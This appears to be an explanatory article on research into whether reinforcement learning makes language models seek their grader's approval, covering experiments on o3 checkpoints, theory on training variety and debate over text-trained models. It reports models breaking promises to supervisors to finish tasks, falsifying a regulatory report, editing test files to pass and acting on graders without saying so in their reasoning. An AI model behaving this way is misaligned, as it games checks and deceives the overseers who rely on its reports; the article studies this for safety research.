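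The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If each copy wrote in whichever style it believed the grader liked, the model was sensitive to the grader. The researchers left out examples of AI systems following these preferences, because a model might simply have imitated them.

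They checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

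In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The figures show how often models broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
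|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's rate was close to that 87% before it read any documents. The checkpoint already behaved as if finishing the task mattered most, and it became honest mostly when it learned that the grader favored honesty. A second test, in which models could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut the model's promise-breaking well below the original rate. The researchers suspect this is because both discussed honesty at length. Training on text about a virtue apparently made the model practise it more, whichever authority wanted it. By the late checkpoint, the effect of the same documents depended much more on what they said about the grader.

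Models that had learned to cheat were especially sensitive to the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with rewards for passing tests, and it learned to edit the test files. On one coding style, this model shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had also learned to edit tests shifted only 15 points, up from 2.

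The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run, and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their own documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably.

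Evidence from newer models suggests that o3 isn't a complete exception. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents how easy a training environment is to exploit. During training, the model came to distinguish more strongly between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and its unspoken reasoning about graders increased. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

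### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

A model doesn't have to think about its grader to score well. *Physics of RL* points out that, in the extreme case, it could memorise good actions for every training environment. Memorising becomes less practical as the number of environments grows. Suppose a developer runs a million attempts, split evenly across the environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one gets practice from 100,000 attempts. With 10,000 environments, it gets practice from 100. A habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so it can get practice from all million attempts, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to others. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that such a habit may also improve faster with practice than other strategies, and so become common even if it works badly at first.

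*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training set-ups.

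This prediction is awkward for developers, because they also train models on varied tasks to make them more capable. Amodei gave generalisation as the reason for this variety. If he and the prediction are both right, the training that teaches a model general skills also favours a general interest in the grader, and developers can't avoid that interest just by adding more environments. They would need environments where pursuing the grader's approval earns less reward than doing what the developers intended, which is difficult when the grader awards the reward.

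Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two more reasons to expect reward-seeking. The goal is simple, and a model that has it needs no extra reasoning about how to achieve something else. Both reasons also apply to related motives, such as aiming at whatever makes training favour the model's current behaviour.

Animals pursue food, safety and mates rather than evolutionary success itself. Pursuing these things usually led to surviving offspring in the past, and no animal could aim at spreading its genes before people discovered genes. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about reinforcement learning, test suites and graders before it receives its first reward. This gives the model a concept of the process that is selecting it, which evolution couldn't give an animal. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase partly because models are becoming better at recognising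 their own situation.

### Familiar, or only familiar-looking?

Starting from human text has advantages for safety. A text-trained model already has concepts such as a promise, a lie and a supervisor, so developers can explain what they want in ordinary language and read much of the model's reasoning. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub and works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future systems. He thought it would be a close choice between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would each want after ideal reflection, but that he would probably choose Claude.

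The opposing argument is that training on text makes a model look familiar, but reward changes its motives. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what its grader wants will pass the same tests as an honest model, and training it to behave better may only teach it what the grader wants in those situations. Reading the model's written reasoning can help reveal reward-seeking, but it misses some cases. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

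An agent that learned only from experience would have the same problem. Reward would have shaped its drives from the beginning, and its developers would share no language with it. It would start without the concept of a grader, which might delay reward-seeking, but a capable agent could learn from experience what determines its reward. Højmark and colleagues could change what o3 believed about its grader because o3 had learned to absorb beliefs from documents. They warn that much more reinforcement learning could reshape a model's internal concepts until documents no longer describe them well, and developers would then lose some of the advantage of starting with text.

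The two safety arguments predict different results from very long training runs. If the starting character matters most, models pretrained on different text should still behave differently after far more reinforcement learning than o3 received. If reward matters most, they should converge on whatever behaviour their graders reward and differ mainly in how they talk.
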